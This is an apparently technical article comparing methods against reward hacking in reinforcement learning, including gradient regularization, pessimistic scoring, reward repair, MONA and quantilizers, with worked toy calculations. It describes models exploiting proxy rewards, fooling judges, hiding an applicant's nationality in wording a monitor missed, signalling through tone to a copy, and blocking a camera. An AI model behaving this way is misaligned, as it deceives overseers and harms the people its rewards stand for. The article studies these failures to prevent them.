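The algorithm computes the gradient $g$, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, computes the gradient again and restores the weights. It then updates the policy using $g$ plus $\gamma$ times the estimate. In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so $g$ cancels out and the update uses only the gradient computed at the shifted weights. Both gradients use the same sampled answers, so the method adds little time. In one setup, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

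### From flat peaks to accurate rewards

The theoretical argument has three steps:

1. Penalizing the gradient favors flat maxima, where small changes in the weights barely reduce the proxy reward.
2. Suppose the policy draws actions from a Gaussian of fixed width. Changing the weights shifts its mean, so at a flat maximum small shifts in the action barely reduce the reward either. If the proxy is also smooth, the policy rarely samples two nearby actions with very different proxy rewards.
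3. Suppose the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between actions. Two actions a distance $\delta$ apart then differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If their proxy rewards differ by more than some $K>L\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about that pair.

The last step gives a bound. Reward models usually assume that a person prefers the better of two actions with probability $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in reward. Let $p$ be the probability that two actions from the policy lie within $\delta$ of each other but differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward. The proxy's loss when it predicts preferences then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

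$$2\bigl(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\bigr)^2\,p.$$

Since this is only a lower bound on the error, reducing it to zero does not prove the proxy accurate, because a proxy can be smoothly wrong over a large region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favor regions where the proxy reward is flat but wrong, and that this could even cause reward hacking, though they didn't see it happen.

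The shop's main exploit, paying everybody, seems to lie in such a region. A customer with a false claim probably rates a refund of 150 dollars about as highly as one of 151, so the reward is nearly flat there. Gradient regularization would be more useful against a glitch that adds stars for one exact refund amount.

The penalty may not prevent collapse either. Shen's bound implies that a softmax policy with almost no entropy has a gradient near zero, so a policy that always sends the same refund would incur almost no penalty.

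### Comparisons with a KL penalty

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models as percentages. The chat column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a fixed comparison answer, and the other columns show accuracy on grade-school mathematics. In the mathematics runs, either a program or a small language model scored the answers during training.

| Training | Chat, 3B | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Model judge, 0.5B | Model judge, 1.5B |
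|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 44.2 | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2 | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Gradient regularization did best in every column, with its largest advantages where the model could fool a judge. The chat comparison is fairer because the researchers tuned the strength of the KL penalty for chat but not for mathematics. In mathematics, they also used a higher learning rate for gradient regularization, which may explain part of the gap. On smaller chat models, the advantage over the KL penalty was only 1.6 points.

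In a run without a penalty, the gradient norm rose as the model began to exploit the judge, so developers could monitor the norm as a warning sign. An exploit in a flat region, where the gradient stays small, would not trigger the warning.

### Continuous heads and text

The theory suits a continuous action head better than the text models in these experiments. Robot policies often output Gaussian motor commands, and the distance between two commands is easy to define. Distance is harder to define for text, since "refund 20" and "refund 200" differ by one character but the second refunds ten times as much.

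But being able to measure the distance between actions doesn't make the true reward smooth. A slightly tighter grip can break a glass, and a refund one cent above the purchase price may violate the shop's rules. Latent vectors also have distances between them, yet adding moderate noise to them can leave a model unable to finish its answer.

The published method would also need changes for a new head. For stability, Ackermann and colleagues shift only the network's middle layers when they compute the second gradient, so the penalty ignores sharpness in the new head's weights. The penalty may also start out very weak. If engineers make the last layer's weights a hundred times smaller, as *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* recommends, the gradient that reaches the middle layers shrinks about a hundredfold, and its square about 10,000-fold.

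### Pessimistic scoring

A pessimistic score subtracts an uncertainty estimate $u$ from the reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{pess}}(y)=r(y)-\lambda\,u(y).$$

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty from prediction error. They train a small second network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for a language model's ordinary responses. The second network predicts these features well for familiar responses and badly for unusual ones, so its squared error can serve as $u$.

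They tested this with best-of-$n$ selection from up to 512 responses by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best $n$ and then at $n = 512$. They trained the predictor only on grade-school problems.

| Selection by | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | Varied hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
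| Uncertainty only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward minus uncertainty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Pessimism prevented most of the decline on grade-school problems. On the harder sets, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it worked best. Some of the benefit may come from detecting bad formatting. In one example, a long wrong answer fell from 1st to 996th among 1,000 responses, but that answer had also ignored the required format.

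A more accurate predictor gave worse results, probably because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

### What counts as typical for a new action

The predictor's training data act as a reference distribution, but only samples are needed, not their probabilities. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the data came from the language model itself. If the shop did the same with a frozen model that almost never issues refunds, fair and unfair refunds would both look unusual, and the score would favor refusing everyone. Training the predictor on a random head's outputs would make random refunds look normal. The shop would need examples of acceptable refunds in the new format, such as converted records of its clerks' decisions.

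Even with good data, penalizing a reward model's uncertainty can leave bad actions with high scores. A customer who receives an undeserved refund really does give five stars, and a model can predict this with complete confidence, so the penalty would not lower the score.

The same applies when designers measure uncertainty by disagreement among several reward models, known as an ensemble. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that common ways of combining an ensemble's predictions are limits or approximations of one formula:

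$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

If three models predict ratings of 5, 5 and 1, the mean is 3.67. The formula gives 3.48 when $\beta$ is 10 and 1.27 when $\beta$ is 0.25. If all three predict 5, the formula gives 5 for any $\beta$. The formula is derived from the KL-penalized objective, with $\beta$ as the penalty weight, so this form of pessimism still assumes a reference policy.

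*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) adds disagreement among simulated human annotators to the estimate. This could help the shop if its staff scored refunds alongside customers.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a model more conservatively on fixed data can increase reward hacking when the model later learns from its own attempts.

### The worst reward consistent with the proxy

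The worst case that Liu and colleagues train against has an exact form. With both rewards rescaled as in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, any true reward $Z$ with correlation $r$ to the proxy $\tilde Z$ equals

$$Z=r\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W,$$

where $W$ has mean zero and standard deviation one and is uncorrelated with the proxy. An adversary that chooses the true reward controls only $W$. It gives low values to whatever the trained policy does more often than the reference, except where the proxy already accounts for the change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst average true reward is

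$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})-\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z]\bigr)^2}.$$

Training maximizes this quantity. When the policy that pays everybody is compared with the coin-flipping reference, the correlation is 0.2, and the proxy gain and chi-squared divergence are both 1. The second term is then zero, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 standard deviations, which equals the true improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guaranteed only 0.1. Against the reference that judges 95% of claims correctly, the worst-case loss from paying everybody is about 2.5 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 1.6.

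A variant may partly avoid the need for a reference policy that already takes the new actions. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for the shop might include the amount paid and whether the claim had a receipt. The worst case then depends on the policy's average feature values rather than its action probabilities. If the clerks' records show how those features vary, they can limit the worst case even for a command no clerk ever wrote.

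None of Liu and colleagues' environments adds an action, so this use is untested. It also depends on choosing the right features. When they evaluated policies on rewards that included features absent from training, the linear variant did worse, while the general method's results hardly changed.

### Repairing the reward from comparisons

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designer's proxy reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward and pair some of its runs with runs from a reference policy. A person says which run in each pair is better, and the algorithm refits the correction to all the answers so far. Like Damani and colleagues' discriminator, the correction adapts as the policy changes, but it is learned from the person's judgments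 instead of demonstrations.

Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the training loss favors small ones. It penalizes corrections to pairs that the proxy already ranked properly. If the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the loss penalizes corrections to the better run, so training tends to lower the worse run's score instead. This suits exploits, since they usually earn too much reward. Both penalties weaken over time in case the proxy has other faults.

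The method matched or beat the alternatives on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference on all four. It also worked about as well when the reference was a randomly initialized policy. A random action head can provide useful comparisons even though it is a bad policy to stay close to.

The designer's proxy reward still has to contain some knowledge of the task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a random reward in the tomato gridworld, repairing it did not produce near-optimal performance. They also prove, under strong assumptions, that once the policy stops changing, it performs at least as well as the reference policy, but this is a weak guarantee if the reference is random.

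The shop could run its model and a random head on old claims and have a manager compare the results. The manager would have to recognize false claims, since the correction can learn only from errors that somebody notices. In the experiments, a simulator made the comparisons using the true reward, so real managers would probably be less reliable. Repairs can also fail under further training. In the glucose task, a new policy eventually got worse when it was trained for much longer than during the repair.

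### Myopic training with approval

Some exploits are hard to notice because each step looks harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for such plans without requiring anyone to detect them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits it only with

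$$r_t+A_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $A_t$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing the outcome.

Suppose the shop's model can set the refund rule to "always pay". Ordinary training credits that command for every good rating that follows. MONA does not, and a manager who reads the command under MONA would probably disapprove of it.

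In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan using only the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in subtle wording changes that a monitor missed. Training with MONA, using the same rewards and monitor, did not teach it to do this.

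In a gridworld, an agent could block a camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's data that ordinary training led to this exploit 91.5% of the time, while agents trained with MONA never used it and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. But the approval scores in this test came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which a team with a new tool would not have. When Heath replaced them with learned approval, the best run still had no exploits but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Those runs were very short, so the agent may have needed more training.

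The protection works only if the approval does not depend on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The trained model learned to signal nationality to the copy through the text's tone, and the exploit returned.

MONA does not prevent single-step exploits. Paying a false claim earns five stars immediately, so only the manager's disapproval could outweigh that reward. If the shop treats a whole conversation as one step, any trick within it becomes a single-step exploit. But if each message is a step, a useful early question gets no credit for the better decision it leads to, unless the manager sees the point of asking it.

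## One small problem solved under each constraint

The shop's conversations are too varied for anyone to calculate exactly what each constraint would do, but the calculation is possible for a much smaller problem. Suppose a tool accepts 1,000 different calls, and an agent makes one of them and then stops.

| Kind of call | Number of calls | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 900 | 0 | 0 |
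| Helps | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 1 | 2 | −100 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy with no constraint always uses the exploit and earns −100. An agent that always helps earns 1. One that picks a call at random earns −0.001 on average, because the harm from the single exploit slightly outweighs the good from the 99 helpful calls.

### Constraints that use no data

At the optimum under an entropy bonus with temperature $\beta$, each call's probability is proportional to its weight, $e^{\text{proxy}/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a useless call has a weight of 1, a helpful one 2.72 and the exploit 7.39. The weights of all the calls add up to 1,176, so the agent uses the exploit 0.6% of the time and helps 23% of the time, for an average true reward of −0.40. With $\beta=0.2$, a helpful call has a weight of 148 and the exploit 22,026. The agent then uses the exploit 59% of the time, and its average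 true reward is −58.

The second policy has not collapsed. Its entropy is 2.7 nats, the same as if it chose evenly among 15 calls, yet it uses the exploit more than half the time.

No other temperature would make the average true reward positive, because that requires the agent to help more than 100 times as often as it uses the exploit. The uniform policy, which is the bonus's reference, helps only 99 times as often. By the ratio of optimal probabilities that He and colleagues give, training at any temperature makes the exploit more common relative to helping, because its proxy reward is higher. Under random choice, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of −0.10, so the score does not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy.

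A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ and a uniform base picks at random from the 100 best-scoring calls, which are the exploit and the 99 helpful ones. It picks the exploit with probability 0.01 and earns $0.99-1=-0.01$ on average. This is far better than the entropy bonus at $\beta=0.2$, but slightly worse than choosing at random from all the calls.

### Adding demonstrators

Now suppose that human demonstrators help half the time, use the exploit once in a million calls and otherwise do nothing. With a KL penalty toward their behavior and $\beta=0.2$, the total weights are 0.5 for doing nothing, 74.2 for helping and 0.022 for the exploit. The exploit's probability is therefore 0.0003, and the average true reward is 0.96. Quantilizing over the demonstrators' behavior with $q=0.1$ gives an exploit probability of 0.00001 and an average true reward of about 1.00.

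These two constraints differ in strength as well as form. The KL-penalized policy uses the exploit 295 times as often as the demonstrators, and the quantilizer only ten times as often. Raising $\beta$ to 0.57 would lower the KL policy's exploit rate to the quantilizer's, but the KL policy would then help only 85% of the time.

The quantilizer's lead depends on how often the demonstrators help. If they helped only 5% of the time, half of the quantilizer's choices would do nothing, and it would earn 0.50, while the KL policy would earn 0.62. The quantilizer would again earn about 1.00 if $q$ were lowered to 0.05, but someone would have to know to lower it.

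The KL weight is also easy to get wrong. The average true reward peaks at 0.97 when $\beta$ is about 0.235, but it is −3.3 at $\beta=0.1$.

### Counting updates in a trust region

A trust region has no fixed reference, so the useful calculation is how many updates it takes to reach the exploit. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, limited each update to an average of 0.01 nats in all their experiments. For small steps, the KL divergence is about half the squared distance between the two policies, an approximation that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes in its account of the method. Each update therefore covers a distance of at most

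$$\sqrt{2\times0.01}\approx0.141.$$

The distance in question comes from geometry. As *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) explains, replacing each probability $p$ with $2\sqrt p$ turns every distribution into a point on a sphere of radius two. The distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest path between their points along the surface:

$$d(P,Q)=2\arccos\sum_a\sqrt{P(a)\,Q(a)}.$$

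If $P$ is uniform and $Q$ always picks the exploit, only one term of the sum is not zero, and

$$d=2\arccos\sqrt{1/1000}\approx3.08.$$

Sharon and Kuhnle (2026), in *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?*, show that the number of limited-length steps needed to follow a path is about the path's length divided by the step length. It therefore takes about 22 updates to go from the uniform policy to one that always chooses the exploit.

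That is the shortest route, but training on the proxy takes a longer one. Helpful calls also score above average, so the policy moves partway toward them before it turns to the exploit. If every update gains as much proxy reward as the limit allows, the path has a length of about 4.1 and takes 29 updates. The policy passes through the entropy-bonus optimum for $\beta=1$ after about three updates and the one for $\beta=0.2$ after about 19.

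Starting from the demonstrators' policy hardly changes the number of updates. The exploit is a thousand times rarer under that policy, but the shortest route still takes about 22 updates, and the route that follows the proxy takes about 32. The true reward along the way does change. It rises to 0.97 around the ninth update and is negative by about the twelfth. A team that tested the policy after 10 and 20 updates would measure about 0.95 and then −40.

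### An exploit with 100 spellings

Suppose the tool also accepts 99 other spellings of the exploit, such as ones with extra spaces or reordered arguments. There are now 1,099 calls, though the tool can do nothing new. The uniform quantilizer picks from the top 109.9 calls, and 100 of those are the exploit. It uses the exploit 91% of the time and earns −91.

The quantilizer's guarantee still holds, but random choice now leads to the exploit 9.1% of the time, and the quantilizer raises that tenfold, to 91%. The base distribution became worse because somebody made the tool accept looser syntax.

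The entropy bonus has the same problem. At $\beta=1$, the exploit's probability rises from 0.6% to 39%. Mohammadpour and colleagues' correction for the number of actions doesn't help, because the logarithm of the number of calls grows by only 1.4%. In a trust region, the minimum number of updates needed to go from choosing uniformly to always choosing the exploit falls from 22 to 18.

Extra spellings can also make a constraint look better than it is. If each helpful call had 100 spellings and the exploit only one, the uniform quantilizer would earn 0.91.

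*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes rewarding variety in the outcomes of actions instead of in the actions themselves, which removes the effect of how calls are spelled. But even if calls are grouped correctly, a uniform policy over the groups can be a bad reference. If the designers count three outcomes here (nothing, help and harm), the reference policy does harm a third of the time, and at $\beta=1$ the agent would use the exploit 67% of the time.

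The demonstrators' results stay the same if they still use the exploit once in a million calls, counting all spellings together. A model trained to imitate them might instead give each spelling a probability of one in a million, which adds up to one in 10,000 across 100 spellings.

### Changing the other numbers

The table shows the average true reward when one feature of the problem changes at a time. In the column for 100 spellings, the demonstrators' total exploit rate stays at one in a million.

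| Constraint | Original problem | Exploit costs 10, not 100 | Exploit scores 3, not 2 | Exploit has 100 spellings | Demonstrators exploit once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, $\beta=1$ | −0.40 | 0.17 | −1.5 | −39 | −0.40 |
| Entropy bonus, $\beta=0.2$ | −58 | −5.5 | −99.5 | −99 | −58 |
| Quantilizer, uniform base | −0.01 | 0.89 | −0.01 | −91 | −0.01 |
| KL to demonstrators, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.96 | 0.99 | −3.2 | 0.96 | −1.9 |
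| Quantilizer, demonstrators as base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The uniform quantilizer's result changes the most. It is close to zero in the original problem only because the gains from 99 helpful calls almost cancel a loss of 100. Other numbers make the method look very good or very bad.

In the original problem, both methods that use the demonstrators did better than both that use uniform choice, but this order also depends on the numbers. When the exploit scores 3, the KL penalty does worse than the uniform quantilizer, because the exploit's weight grows exponentially with its score. The quantilizers' results are the same in both columns because the exploit already ranked first.

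Quantilizing over the demonstrators earns a positive reward in every column, but with $q=0.1$ the reward would become negative if the loss from the exploit exceeded about 100,000. With the KL penalty, the reward becomes negative once the loss exceeds about 3,400.

With exact updates, the trust region fails whenever the exploit has the highest proxy reward and a nonzero initial probability. Cutting the limit on each update to a quarter of its value only raises the minimum number of updates needed to reach the exploit from 22 to about 44.

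### Sequences of calls

A real agent makes many calls, and over 1,000 independent calls the KL policy has a 26% chance of using the exploit at least once, compared with 1% for the demonstrator-based quantilizer. If a single use can do lasting damage, such as deleting the shop's records, this chance matters more than the averages in the table. When the quantilizer chooses each call separately, its factor of ten also compounds, as it did with five days of refund requests.

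### Errors in learning

The calculations use exact probabilities, but a training program has only samples. In batches of 1,000 calls, an agent that starts from the demonstrators' policy would at first sample the exploit about once in 1,000 batches. It might settle on helpful calls without ever finding the exploit, and the trust region would then appear to have worked. Schulman and colleagues likewise leave errors in estimating advantages out of their theory.

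Ordinary gradient training also favors answers that are already likely. Li and colleagues show that it widens the gap between a likelier answer and a less likely one with the same reward, even when every prompt has its own parameters. For the same reason, when training starts from the demonstrators' policy, its initial push toward the exploit is about 1,700 times weaker than its push toward each helpful call, although the exploit scores higher. The 32 updates calculated above assume a method that corrects for this, such as trust region policy optimization.

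A network's shared weights also affect how well a repair to the reward works. Li and colleagues compared two fixes to a faulty checker. Both fixes removed the same number of errors, but the resulting true accuracies differed by up to 38 percentage points. The more effective fix removed mistakes that the model repeated across prompts.

The example also takes the demonstrators' exploit rate as known. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the shop would need about three million recorded calls without an exploit. A record of 1,000 calls without an exploit can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, and at that rate the quantilizer would earn −2.0 and the KL policy −46.

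If a clone sometimes makes a call that the demonstrators never make, its performance has no guaranteed lower limit, as Carey proves.

### Unknown rewards

A designer who knew the values in the last column of the first table would block the exploit. But designers usually see only the proxy, and before training they may not know how high it can go. This matters because a KL penalty is small when a rare action becomes somewhat more common. Raising the exploit's probability from one in a million to 1% adds about 0.08 nats, which is a penalty of 0.016 points at $\beta=0.2$. If the exploit scored 100 instead of 2, the same change would raise the average proxy reward by about one point.

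*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) generalizes this to heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. It proves that some policies can then reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the reference and no gain in true reward. Accepting only outputs above a very high score, as a quantilizer with a tiny $q$ does, can fail in the same way. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, a KL penalty can work well.

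The evidence on actual reward models is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two of them and found mostly light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring text. The best they found was so improbable that a chat model producing it 1% of the time would diverge by 13 nats from its normal behavior, for a gain of a few hundredths of a point. But light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

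A reward with a fixed maximum, such as a five-star rating, rules out the heavy-tailed failure but does not limit the harm. The exploit in this example scores only one point more than a helpful call, but it causes a harm of 100.
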